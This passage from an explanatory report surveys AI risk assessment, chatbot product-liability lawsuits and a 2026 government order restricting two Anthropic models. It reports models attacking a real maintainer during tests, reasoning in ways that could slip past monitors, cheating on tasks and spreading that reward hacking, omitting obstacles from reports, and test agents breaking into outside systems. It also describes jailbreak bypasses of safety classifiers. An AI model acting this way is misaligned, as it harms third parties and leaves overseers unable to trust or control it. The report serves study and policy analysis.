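So accurate information changed the model's answers but not its actions, while a direct prohibition changed its actions most of the time. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect motivated reasoning, meaning that the model tended to reach whatever conclusion let it carry on. For example, it found a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant in the project and inferred that the maintainer was an AI, even though many human programmers keep such a file.

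The researchers ran the same experiment on other models. Six of the seven they report, including two from OpenAI, frequently attacked even though they said, when asked, that this would harm real people. Claude Opus 5.5 never attacked. The researchers think this may be partly because it was more likely to reason that someone was testing its alignment, so its better record is hard to interpret. They left GPT-6 Astra out of the comparison because it recognised the simulation too often.

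The experiment is also limited because it starts from a single incident, and the other models were continuing work that Mythos 5 had begun. The result also depended on how the question was worded. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found a clear gap between what models said and what they did in just three models.

AISI accepted part of the blame, writing in August that, to some degree, "our evaluation design choices and specific configurations enabled the behaviour". The malicious code could not have reached the maintainer without internet access. A different model in the same test might have left the maintainer alone. The danger depended on both the model and the setting, so an assessor could reasonably demand changes to either.

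Missing context explains more in the four incidents described in Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), in which Claude models broke into real companies' systems during tests. The evaluators had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the open internet. Mythos 5, by contrast, kept attacking in the replay after receiving accurate information about its setting.

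### How far the setting can change behaviour

Sometimes a few instructions can largely correct a model's fault. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) reports that in two tests the new models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to fail to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Extra instructions in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, substantially reduced these omissions. The fault remains in the model, so a company that builds its own agent on GPT-6.2 Astra may have to write similar instructions itself. An assessor could miss the problem by testing only Codex, or exaggerate it by testing only the bare model.

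Instructions are not always so effective. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, gave 22 models 23 hacking tasks under three sets of instructions. With no warning against cheating, the models cheated in 33.0% of runs. The strictest version listed forbidden behaviour and threatened automatic failure, and the rate fell to 8.5%. Eight models still passed some tasks by cheating, and the warnings led four models to cheat more. Deployers therefore have to test an instruction on the model they use.

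Other agents are also part of the setting, and they can make a model much more likely to cheat. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with six leading models and more than 20,000 agents. Agents rarely cheated alone, but 94% did when the shared record showed that a teammate's cheat had passed. The effect carried over to a new problem with an empty record, where 70% of agents that had earlier seen a cheat succeed cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had earlier seen an empty record.

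Gray Swan found large differences between models given the same tasks. Vaid found that agents' behaviour also varied widely depending on what they saw. These results are compatible. A low score for one agent working alone is evidence about the model, but only weak evidence about how a team of 50 copies would behave if they could read each other's work.

### Safe because it is not capable enough

A model with harmful tendencies may still pose little risk if it is not good enough at acting on them. In October 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, assessed Anthropic's claim that catastrophic harm from misalignment (a model not reliably acting as its developer intends) was unlikely as of July. In its *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR's best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models' abilities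 were limited. It put less weight on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. METR called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

Safety engineers would call this an inability argument. As McDermid and colleagues explain it, the claim is that a model cannot cause an unacceptable outcome in any realistic setting. An argument of this kind can clear a model for every use at once, but it lasts only as long as the inability does. The risk can be written roughly as

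**harms per year = tasks × chance of an attempt × chance of success × chance that safeguards fail**

Suppose agents carry out a million long tasks a year, make a seriously harmful attempt in one task in 100,000, and succeed in one attempt in 1,000. Even without safeguards, they would cause 0.01 harms a year, or one a century. If a new model were equally inclined to make such attempts but succeeded half the time, there would be five harms a year. Safeguards that stopped nine attempts in 10 would reduce that to one every two years, still 50 times the original rate.

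A judgment that a model is unable to cause harm can become wrong even if the model's weights stay the same. Better tools, access to more sensitive systems or more agents working together could raise its chance of causing harm. Evaluators can also misjudge the model's limits. McDermid and colleagues doubt how strong an inability argument can be when nobody fully understands how the model works. Evaluators who clear a model on these grounds should therefore name the version and tools they tested and say which changes would require a new assessment.

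Once a developer can no longer argue that a model is unable to cause harm, the case for safety has to rest on evidence that safeguards would stop the model or that it would behave well without them. METR had doubts about both. It had seen examples, withheld from the public version of Anthropic's report, that made the company's monitoring look weaker than the public evidence suggested. A model's motivated reasoning can also make it harder to monitor. Järviniemi and colleagues cite Anthropic's analysis of a separate incident of its own, which found that the company's monitor would probably have missed Mythos 5's behaviour because the model's invalid reasoning would have made its actions seem justified.

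## Are courts treating chatbots as defectively designed products?

In May 2025 a US judge let a mother argue that a chatbot app was a defective product, and many similar lawsuits have followed. The ruling did not establish that the chatbot was defective or that it caused a death, because it came early in the case, when a judge assumes the plaintiff's account is true and decides only whether the law would allow a claim. To settle those questions, a court usually has one injury, one set of chat logs and two sides that disagree about the cause, whereas researchers can give the same task to 20 models and compare the results.

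### The Character.AI case

Sewell Setzer was 14 when he began using Character.AI in April 2023. The app, then rated for ages 12 and over, lets users chat with AI characters, including fictional people and celebrities. His mother, Megan Garcia, alleges that he became addicted within a couple of months and felt he had fallen in love with a chatbot based on a character from *Game of Thrones*. He also used a chatbot that presented itself as a licensed therapist. His real therapist did not know about the app and blamed social media for his decline. He died by suicide in February 2024, moments after a last exchange with the *Game of Thrones* chatbot.

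Garcia sued the app's maker, Character Technologies, along with its two founders and Google. The defendants argued that the app was a service, not a product, and that the First Amendment protected its output as speech. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.* (2025), Judge Anne Conway of the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida let most of the claims go ahead.

Conway noted that courts do not generally treat ideas, words or images as products. But a Florida court had allowed a person hit by a Lyft driver to bring a product claim alleging that Lyft's app had distracted the driver. That claim concerned how the app worked, not its ideas. Conway likewise treated Character.AI as a product to the extent that Garcia's claims arose from defects in the app "rather than ideas or expressions within the app". Garcia could therefore complain that the app did not check ages, had no way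 to report problems, did not let users exclude indecent content and gave its characters human mannerisms, such as stuttering.

The claim against Google relied on the component-part rule, under which a supplier can be liable for helping to build its part into a defective product. Garcia alleged that Google had built the underlying model and supplied computing power the app needed to run. Conway thought this was enough, although she would have rejected a claim that Character Technologies had merely used technology similar to Google's. A company that supplies a model can therefore face a design claim over another company's app, at least if the supplier was closely involved.

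Conway was "not prepared" to hold at that stage that the chatbot's output was speech. The defendants had compared it to video games, which the First Amendment protects, but had not explained why words generated by a language model express anything. The free-speech group FIRE calls this analysis "cursory" in its *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* and points out that courts have rejected similar claims against other media for decades. The objection has some force, because Conway left the question open and another judge could hold that the output is speech.

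No jury weighed the evidence. In January 2026 the companies agreed to settle, and the court dismissed the case, giving the parties 90 days to finalise the agreement or reopen the lawsuit, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). Families in Colorado, New York and Texas also settled. By then Character.AI had restricted who could use open-ended chat, barring under-18s but keeping it available to adults.

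### Where design ends and ideas begin

The distinction between design and ideas protects publishers. In 1991 a federal appeals court rejected a product claim against the publisher of a mushroom encyclopedia after readers who relied on it ate poisonous mushrooms and became severely ill. If a false sentence could make a book defective, publishers would have to guarantee everything they printed, and juries would decide which ideas were safe to sell. But because text is nearly all that a chatbot produces, treating everything about that text as ideas could let a developer avoid most design claims, no matter how it trained the model.

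A language model's style and content come from the same weights, so some safer designs would change both, whereas a publisher can change a book's binding without changing the words.

| Alleged defect | Safer design | Would it restrict what the chatbot can discuss? |
|---|---|---|
| No age check | Verify ages | No, for users who pass |
| No way to report a harmful chat | Add a reporting tool | No |
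| Human mannerisms | Remove hesitations and typing dots | No, but it changes the style |
| Excessive flattery | Retrain the model to agree less | Partly, because its opinions would change |
| Harmful answers about suicide | Refuse them or end the conversation | Yes |

Conway treated the chatbot's human mannerisms as part of its design, although some of them appear only in the text it produces. She also reasoned that Setzer's harmful conversations "were only possible because of the alleged design defects". This reasoning is convincing for age checks, because a working check would have prevented all of his conversations. But if courts applied it more widely, lawyers could reframe almost any complaint about content as a complaint about a missing filter.

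A more sensible test seems to be whether the developer made a general choice about how the chatbot would behave. Training a model to flatter millions of people is such a choice, even though flattery consists of words. This test would settle whether a claim is about design, but a judge would still have to decide whether the First Amendment allowed the claim.

### The lawsuits over ChatGPT

Adam Raine, who was 16, died by suicide in April 2025. In August his parents sued OpenAI in San Francisco. They allege that ChatGPT, which he had first used for schoolwork, became his closest confidant, discouraged him from turning to his family and gave him information about suicide methods. They also allege that OpenAI's monitoring flagged hundreds of his messages for self-harm, but that the company did not end the conversations or alert anyone.

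Other families sued, and in February 2026 Judge Stephen Murphy grouped 12 cases for joint handling as the *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, or JCCP 5431 (San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026) lists them). The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) describes eight of them, five of which concern the deaths of people aged 16, 17, 23, 26 and 48. Three were adults, so a perfect age check would not have kept them from using ChatGPT.

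In their request for joint handling, the plaintiffs blame several features for making users psychologically dependent:

- a memory that stores intimate personal details
- humanlike mannerisms that suggest empathy
- flattery that mirrors and affirms users' emotions
- prompts to continue the conversation
- availability at any hour, which can displace human relationships

The Raines want OpenAI to verify users' ages, provide parental controls, automatically end conversations about methods of self-harm, and refuse requests about those methods in a way that users cannot get around. They argue that such refusals are feasible because ChatGPT already refused requests for copyrighted text outright, while OpenAI told it only to take extra care with requests about suicide. The copyright safeguard is good evidence that a safer design was possible, although recognising a copyrighted passage may be easier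 than recognising a person in danger.

OpenAI denied liability in November 2025. Its lawyers said that Raine had suicidal thoughts long before he used ChatGPT, that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had evaded its safeguards. They also said his use breached the terms of service, which require parental consent for minors and prohibit use for self-harm.

The terms of service are a weak defence to a design claim. California's consumer expectations test covers misuse the maker could reasonably foresee, and a developer can easily foresee that teenagers will ignore an age rule nobody enforces. OpenAI's argument about causation is stronger, because the Raines must show that the design was a substantial factor in their son's death, and a long history of suicidal thoughts makes that harder. They could still win, since a product can also be dangerous because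 it worsens an existing illness.

### What would a safer ChatGPT cost?

The risk-utility test also requires a jury to consider how a safer design would affect everyone else. In October 2025, OpenAI said that about 1.2 million of ChatGPT's 800 million users discussed suicide on it each week, according to JURIST. Suppose a detector flags 95% of those users and wrongly flags 1% of all others. It would correctly flag 1.14 million people and wrongly flag about 8 million, so roughly seven in eight alerts would be mistakes.

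Ending all of those conversations would take a useful service away from millions of people, and cutting off people in danger might hurt some of them. Showing a helpline number would have little downside, but it may not be enough, since OpenAI says ChatGPT repeatedly directed Raine to help. Between these extremes, a developer could move the conversation to a more cautious model, have a trained person review it, or alert a minor's parents.

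The detector would also make fewer mistakes if it acted only after several alerts from the same account. According to his parents, Raine would still have met that condition many times over, which makes their case stronger than one about a single ambiguous message. If they show that the design helped cause his death, OpenAI would have to justify the design under California's risk-benefit test.

No jury in the coordinated cases has yet decided whether ChatGPT is a product or whether its design was defective. The February order settled only how the courts would manage the cases. OpenAI supported joint handling, while Raine's father and another plaintiff opposed it. When KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* covered the proceedings in late 2026, it was still unresolved whether the law could hold OpenAI responsible.

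### One version or every chatbot?

The plaintiffs have mostly challenged one version of ChatGPT. *Case Update*, from Tech Justice Law, one of the groups representing them, describes the lawsuits as arising from GPT-4o, a model OpenAI released in May 2024. In their request for joint handling, the plaintiffs likewise say the cases involve the same product "and even version".

The features they list come from different layers of the product, however. Flattery can come from the weights or the system prompt. Memory is part of the system around the model, and the lack of an age check is a decision about access. Almost every chatbot is available at any hour, so if a jury accepted that complaint on its own, the same reasoning would apply to far more than GPT-4o. The lawyers narrow the claim by presenting the features as a combination. The changes the Raines demand would also leave ChatGPT on the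 market.

The name "GPT-4o" covered several versions of the model, because OpenAI updated it repeatedly. In April 2025, the company withdrew one update after a few days because it had made the model too flattering. Plaintiffs' lawyers therefore need to establish which version a person was using on which dates. The updates may also help them, because another version of the same model is about the best example of a reasonable alternative design they could find.

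The choice between product liability and negligence affects how jurors can use evidence of later safety changes. In California, jurors hearing a strict liability claim can consider a safety improvement the maker introduced after the injury as evidence that the earlier design was defective, but in a negligence claim they generally cannot treat it as proof of fault. OpenAI stopped offering GPT-4o in ChatGPT in February 2026, without a court order.

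### Harm to people who never used the chatbot

In August 2025 Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself. Adams's estate is suing OpenAI in one of the 12 San Francisco cases. Soelberg's estate is suing separately in federal court, in *Lyons v. OpenAI*, and alleges that ChatGPT validated his belief that his mother was spying on him. OpenAI has failed to stop the federal suit, according to The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can't pull plug on family's suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*.

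The two cases concern the same conversations, but one plaintiff represents Soelberg, the user, and the other represents Adams, a bystander. An ordinary ChatGPT user's expectations are a poor test of the danger to Adams. The allegations also differ from the phishing example, in which the model never receives the facts that make a request harmful. If Soelberg described his delusions to ChatGPT, the warning signs were in the conversation.

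In three lawsuits over the mass shooting at Florida State University in April 2025, OpenAI argues that those signs were missing. One plaintiff alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the attack. OpenAI answered that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone, as Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports. It has also argued that a chatbot is not liable when a criminal uses factual information, and that ChatGPT is not a product, according to Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*. Conway's ruling does not bind other federal judges, so they may accept the argument that ChatGPT is not a product. The rest of the defence depends on whether the chat logs contain ordinary factual answers, which would support OpenAI, or repeated signs of a planned attack, which would make a missing safeguard much harder to defend.

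### Claims that do not need a defective product

State governments have taken a different approach. On 14 October 2026, eight attorneys general filed separate but coordinated suits against OpenAI, which Florida had already sued in June. According to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026), the eight states mainly accuse the company of deception, alleging that it claimed its products were safe when they were harmful, particularly to children. They also accuse it of collecting children's data without proper consent.

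In a deception claim, the court compares the product with what the company said about it. If a state wins, the company could in principle comply by making the product safer or by describing it more modestly. Whether a chatbot is lawful could therefore depend on how honestly the company describes it.

Iowa added a separate claim about OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents. In July 2026, agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The Los Angeles Times reported that California sued over that incident on 16 November, calling it a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. Nobody had bought those agents, so these claims concern how a developer runs its tests more than the design of its products.

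Social media companies have already lost a case without a ruling that their platforms were products. In 2023 a California judge held that they were not, partly because each user experiences a platform differently, but allowed negligence claims to continue. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in a case brought by a young woman who blamed their platforms for damage to her mental health. A federal judge handling similar lawsuits instead asked whether each feature, such as an endless feed, resembled a physical product. Families suing over chatbots could win by proving negligence or by showing that a specific feature is a defective product.

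### A lawsuit to halt frontier development

On 12 November 2026 four nonprofits, including the consumer group Public Citizen, sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business to stop them from developing more advanced models. Unlike the families' lawsuits over GPT-4o, which concern one product and specific injuries, this suit covers a whole class of models, including some that don't exist yet.

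The case relies on California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices and lets a court order a company to stop them. The nonprofits do not have to show that anyone bought a model, that it injured a particular person or that a safer design existed. Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) begins with the attack on Hugging Face. It also alleges that AI agents gained unauthorised access to an Australian government healthcare database, tried to hack a university library and sent a false report to the Philadelphia police. The nonprofits also cite warnings from the companies' own leaders that AI could threaten humanity.

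The nonprofits face several obstacles. A private plaintiff must have lost money or property because of the unfair practice, which rules out a claim based only on fear of a future disaster. California's Supreme Court has accepted that an organisation can satisfy this requirement by diverting staff time to respond to a threat to its mission, so the nonprofits may be able to meet it.

The nonprofits must also show that AI development is unfair. Some California courts weigh the harm a practice does against its usefulness, which here would mean weighing nearly everything people do with advanced AI. A judge can also decline to decide a claim that involves complex economic policy if a legislature or agency is better placed to handle it. Henderson and Twerski raised a similar objection to courts judging whole categories of products. The objection is stronger here because an order would stop development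 instead of making companies pay for injuries. Law360's *Sue To Stop AI Armageddon?* reported in September, before the nonprofits sued, that lawyers were sceptical of lawsuits to stop AI in advance.

The incidents are also better evidence for a narrower order than for a halt to developing more capable models. An agent's escape from a test suggests that the developer should isolate its tests properly and monitor them, but it doesn't show that every more capable model would be too dangerous to develop, even under the best controls available. A judge who found the companies' practices unfair could order better controls and leave the question of a halt to legislators.

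### Does "design" fit a trained model?

Ramakrishnan doubts that product liability is the right framework for these cases, partly because, as described earlier, it is hard to call a tendency that emerged in training a design choice. If the developer missed the tendency because it tested too little, jurors need to know how much testing a careful developer would have done. In a design case, however, they must still consider the cost and disadvantages of "an alternative design".

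The point about training weakens design-defect claims less than it first appears to. Chemists find many drugs by screening large numbers of molecules, and courts still ask, if uneasily, whether a drug's design is defective. A retrained model or an added filter can also serve as an alternative design. Inadequate testing is a real difficulty, though, because a jury could examine the finished product closely and still miss the decision that mattered.

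Monitoring is even harder to describe as design, including when software does it. Some developers might use a separate AI model to watch for misuse across all their services. Ramakrishnan points out that a court would then have to decide whether this monitor, which the developer never sells, is part of the product. In a negligence case, the court could instead ask whether the developer had taken reasonable care.

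The Raines' allegations can be framed as a design claim, that ChatGPT lacked an automatic response to hundreds of alerts, or as a negligence claim, that OpenAI had the alerts and failed to act on them. The negligence claim seems more natural, and it would cover failures by staff as well as software.

Suing for both defective design and negligence only partly solves the problem. In a case about a Chevrolet Blazer, a California appeals court held that jurors who found the vehicle's design sound could not also find that General Motors had designed it negligently. Ramakrishnan worries that a jury's attention to the product could weaken a negligence claim about testing or monitoring in the same way.

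The limit of product liability to commercial sale and distribution also leaves out several ways a model could do harm.

| How the harm arises | Product liability | Negligence |
|---|---|---|
| A company sells access to a chatbot | Applies if the court treats the chatbot as a product | Applies |
| A developer publishes weights for commercial advantage | Arguably applies | Applies |
| A developer publishes weights with no commercial motive | Almost certainly does not apply | Applies, unless a court makes an exception |
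| A thief takes weights that the developer stored carelessly | Does not apply | Applies |
| A developer lends a model to an outside tester, and someone steals it | Does not apply | Applies |
| A developer's own internal agent attacks another company | Does not apply | Applies |

Courts could extend product liability to free releases, but a hobbyist who built a small app on a free model might then be liable for a flaw in the weights, because everyone in a product's chain of distribution can be liable for its defects. Ramakrishnan thinks judges would need to make so many exceptions that the law would become unpredictable.

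### A rule for malfunctions

To win a negligence case, injured people must prove what the developer did wrong. This is hard because the evidence is inside the company, and many of the experts who could interpret it have worked for AI developers or depend on them for access to models. Ramakrishnan therefore proposes a malfunction rule: if a model behaves in a clearly flawed way, the plaintiff could take the case to a jury, which could find against the developer without further evidence of carelessness.

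Many states already have a similar rule for products that plainly malfunction. Ramakrishnan suggests that an AI malfunction could be defined either as behaviour that would be a serious crime or intentional wrong if a person did it, or as behaviour that violates a clear expectation of safety held by users or others. Encouraging suicide would count, as would validating a person's obvious delusions that a relative is plotting murder.

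The rule would not make developers automatically liable, because a jury could still decide that a developer had taken reasonable care, and the plaintiff would still have to prove causation. Ramakrishnan notes that judges often accept weaker evidence of causation when the evidence of carelessness is strong. This might help plaintiffs when the victim was already ill.

If the allegations are true, the Raine and Soelberg cases fit the malfunction rule well. The rule would not cover a correct answer to a routine question, even if the person who asked it later committed a crime. It is harder to apply when a chatbot flatters a lonely person for months and no single message is outrageous. The plaintiffs in San Francisco describe that kind of gradual dependency, and the rule might help them little unless judges looked at the conversation as a whole.

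### The case for product liability

Catherine Sharkey made the case for product liability in 2024, before Ramakrishnan's article appeared. In Sharkey's view, product liability has repeatedly adapted to new technology. Injured people could once sue only the seller they had a contract with. Early in the 20th century, when cars had begun to injure people on a new scale, a New York court let a driver sue the manufacturer directly. Strict liability followed as mass production spread.

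Sharkey argues that whether AI is a product should depend on the reasons for product liability, not on whether it is tangible. The same ChatGPT code reaches millions of people, so one flaw can injure many of them, and the developer is well placed to prevent it. A model that a supplier adapts to one law firm's past work is more like a professional service. This approach would avoid Conway's difficult distinction between an app and its ideas, but it would protect speech less, because a bestselling book is also mass-produced.

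Sharkey also thinks product liability can cover much of what happens around the finished model. Lawyers can cite poor testing or badly cleaned training data as part of a design claim. Manufacturers may have to warn about dangers they discover after a sale. In one case, the Supreme Court held that a turbine maker could be liable for failing to warn about asbestos parts that someone else added later. By analogy, a company that learned people were retraining its image generator to make sexual images of children might have to warn about this or build safeguards.

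Ramakrishnan accepts that testing can be evidence in a design claim but thinks the focus on a finished product makes jurors likely to misjudge how much the testing matters. There are too few AI verdicts to check this prediction. It is more certain that product liability leaves a gap for stolen models and internal agents, because the gap follows from the definition of product liability. Sharkey's approach would need negligence or regulation to fill that gap.

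The two also disagree about how lawsuits affect safety research. Sharkey expects the threat of liability to make companies test their products and reveal the risks, as it sometimes has with drugs. Ramakrishnan expects developers to avoid creating evidence that plaintiffs could use. He argues that regulators often give the makers of other dangerous products a reason to test them and disclose the risks, but that AI developers face no comparable pressure. As long as that remains true, his concern seems more pressing. But it also applies to negligence, so it is a better argument for mandatory testing than for choosing one kind of lawsuit over the other.

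Product liability and negligence claims offer different advantages to someone suing a chatbot company in California. A product liability claim can require the developer to justify its design, and it lets the jury hear about later improvements. A negligence claim covers decisions about testing, staffing and security that a design claim may miss, and it survives if the judge rules that a chatbot is not a product.

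## What does the June 2026 order against two Anthropic models show?

The lawsuits over chatbots followed injuries and deaths, but in June 2026 the US government acted against two AI products before anyone had publicly reported an injury from either. Anthropic had built both on the same model, so the case is a good test of whether officials would judge the model itself or how the company deployed it.

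### From restricted to general release

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic supplied it only to selected defenders, to give them a head start on attackers. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* describes the programme, in which partners such as Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, along with more than 40 other organisations, could use the model to find flaws in important software. The software developer Willison (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing*, thought the restriction sounded necessary.

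Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2 June 2026) reported that the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws and that Anthropic was adding about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries. The public still had no access because, Anthropic said, a general release would need safeguards that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built.

On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public, with classifiers that redirected most requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to Opus 4.8. The Glasswing partners received Mythos 5, without the cybersecurity filters. Anthropic reported that outside testers had spent more than 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, a method that unlocks a wide range of forbidden abilities. The UK's AISI had made progress towards a universal jailbreak in a brief test.

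Anthropic solved in a week a problem it had just called unsolved. It says it had doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on these safeguards in the month before launch, which may explain the speed. But an official who read both announcements had some reason to question how the company solved the problem so quickly.

### The order and its reversal

Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. According to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026), Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent about it on 11 June. The next day, officials demanded that Anthropic fix the problem or withdraw the models.

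That evening, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter imposing export controls. The main condition, quoted in Bloomberg's *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026), was that Anthropic needed a licence before supplying either model to any other country or to any "foreign person", wherever that person was. The rule covered foreign nationals living in the United States, including those employed by Anthropic.

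Americans could still legally use both models under the order, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both off for everyone within hours.

On 26 June Lutnick allowed access to Mythos 5 to resume for a list of approved recipients. Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that the list included over 100 US companies and federal agencies. The department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and the public could use Fable 5 again from 1 July.

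### What each side argued

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) called the flaws in Amazon's report minor and said other public models could find them too. The company thought one narrow bypass should not force the recall of a product deployed to hundreds of millions of people. It warned that applying that standard to everyone would essentially stop new releases by all the leading developers.

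The government's reasons come mainly from Lutnick's letters, one official's testimony and comments to journalists, many of them anonymous. An official quoted in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) said the administration did not see other companies' models as national security threats, because they did not surpass the level Mythos had set. The official said any model at that level or above would have to go through the administration first. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau, told a House committee that the order rested on "our evaluation of the risks" and not on a phone call (S&P Global, 2026).

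Anthropic's warning about a halt is convincing if the standard forbids any bypass. Computer Weekly reported that AISI had found some way around every system it had tested. The official's standard was narrower because it exempted models below Mythos's level. But Anthropic expected many other companies to have models at that level within six to 12 months. As they caught up, a rule against any bypass would cover their models too.

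Officials also complained about Anthropic's conduct. David Sacks, a White House adviser, said that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to fix the bypass or withdraw the model, according to Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026). A source close to Anthropic denied that the company had refused to resolve the issue, according to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026). Anthropic also says that the government explicitly approved Fable 5's release.

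Most of the technical facts come from Anthropic, which had a lot to lose from the order. Some outsiders supported its account. Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) describes an open letter against the order, signed by nearly 150 security leaders and organised by Alex Stamos, who used to run security at Facebook. The signatories argued that other leading models had the same issue. Katie Moussouris, who runs a security company, read Amazon's report and thought the government's response was out of proportion, but Anthropic had shown her the report.

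The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, was more sympathetic to the government. Anthropic had judged the model too dangerous to release without safeguards, so the public version could also pose a foreseeable risk to national security if people could easily get around those safeguards. The center's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* compares such a risk to those that might lead a government to intervene against other technologies. The argument depends on how easily people could reach the dangerous abilities, which the two sides disputed.

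### How much risk did the bypass add?

Anthropic later tried to reproduce Amazon's results on weaker models. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several of them, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws. It also reports that every model tested, even the much older Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration code. If so, the marginal risk of the help Amazon's researchers obtained was close to zero.

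Even a harmless result can point to a weakness in the filter, because if Amazon's researchers could get one forbidden answer, someone else might get a worse one. How much this should worry an assessor depends on how often good filters fail in the same way.

AISI's experience suggests that narrow bypasses are common enough to be weak evidence against a filter. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose an assessor starts with a 10% suspicion that a filter is seriously weak. If testers find a narrow bypass in 90% of weak filters and 60% of strong ones, finding one should raise the suspicion only to about 14%. If they find a universal jailbreak in 30% of weak filters and 1% of strong ones, finding one should raise it to about 77%.

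Anthropic also designed Fable 5's filter to block many requests that were probably harmless. It calls this a safety margin, and made it much wider than in any earlier release. A bypass can therefore produce an answer that the filter was meant to block but that would help an attacker very little. Anthropic classified Amazon's finding as this kind of bypass.

Counting bypasses is therefore a poor way to measure safety. A developer that blocks more requests to widen its safety margin also creates more blocks for testers to bypass, so its count can be higher than if it had never blocked those requests. If officials punished every bypass equally, developers could comply most easily by blocking less.

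The order also covered Mythos 5, which had no cybersecurity filters to get around, so the risk lay in who received the model. The government already had doubts about that. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the administration approved a list of 111 organisations for the earlier Mythos model, and that Anthropic then told officials it had added about 50 more. Officials suspected one of the additions, a South Korean telecommunications company, of ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said it quickly cut off a global telecommunications company when the government asked.

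### Was there a safer design, and what did it cost?

During the suspension, Anthropic worked with the government to train a new classifier that blocks Amazon's method in more than 99% of cases. A safer version of Fable 5 was therefore feasible in less than three weeks. Under the risk-utility test, the harm the change prevents must also outweigh its drawbacks.

On Anthropic's account, the change probably fails that test. If weaker models offer the same help, blocking it prevents almost no harm, while Anthropic admits that the new classifier flags more harmless requests during coding and debugging. The original design would then have been acceptable, and the change's main benefit was getting the models back online. On the government's account, the original design was defective because it exposed a dangerous ability and a practical fix was available. Neither account implies that the underlying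 model was defective, because the fix was a filter.

The 99% figure covers only the method that Amazon reported, so it doesn't show how well the filter would block a new one. Attackers can also try repeatedly. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of succeeding, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts would succeed is about 63%. Anthropic says that any answers that get through lack the detail an attacker would need. Repeated attempts would also give Anthropic's monitoring more chances to catch the attacker.

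Anthropic reports that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models for the Commerce Department, examined both the old and new versions of the safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If this is accurate, the department's own testers thought highly of the safeguards that Fable 5 had when the department restricted it. Kessler named CAISI when a member of Congress asked who in the department had assessed the risk.

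Anthropic's announcement gives no figure for the extra false alarms. Before the order, the safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions. If the new classifier raised that rate from 5% to 6%, it would interrupt another 10,000 sessions in every million. Most of those users would lose little, because Opus 4.8 would answer instead. Security professionals would lose more, because many of the actions that Fable 5 blocks are part of routine security testing, as SecurityBrief UK notes.

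The suspension burdened users far more than the new classifier did. Everyone lost Fable 5 for almost three weeks, including people who used it for work unrelated to security, and Glasswing partners lost Mythos 5 for two weeks or longer. Stamos and the other signatories thought this hurt defenders more than attackers, who could turn to other models. The government could have demanded a better filter by a fixed date and left Fable 5 running until then. That would have been the better choice unless attackers could have done great damage in the meantime, and Amazon's findings, as Anthropic describes them, don't suggest that they could.

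### Does restricted supply resemble a prescription?

The arrangement for Mythos 5 resembles the rule for prescription drugs, under which a drug's design is acceptable if informed doctors would prescribe it for at least one class of patients. Here the class is organisations that defend important software. New Glasswing partners had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before they received access.

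The government used similar reasoning when it relaxed the order. In the letter of 26 June, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), Lutnick wrote that the department had evaluated "diversion risks", the danger that the model would end up with the wrong people. He judged the safeguards adequate for the organisations on an attached list and kept the right to change it at any time.

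Those organisations regained access to Mythos 5 five days before the public regained access to Fable 5, although Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards. If officials had ranked the two by what each would do on request, Fable 5 would have returned first. The sequence makes sense only if they also considered who would use each one.

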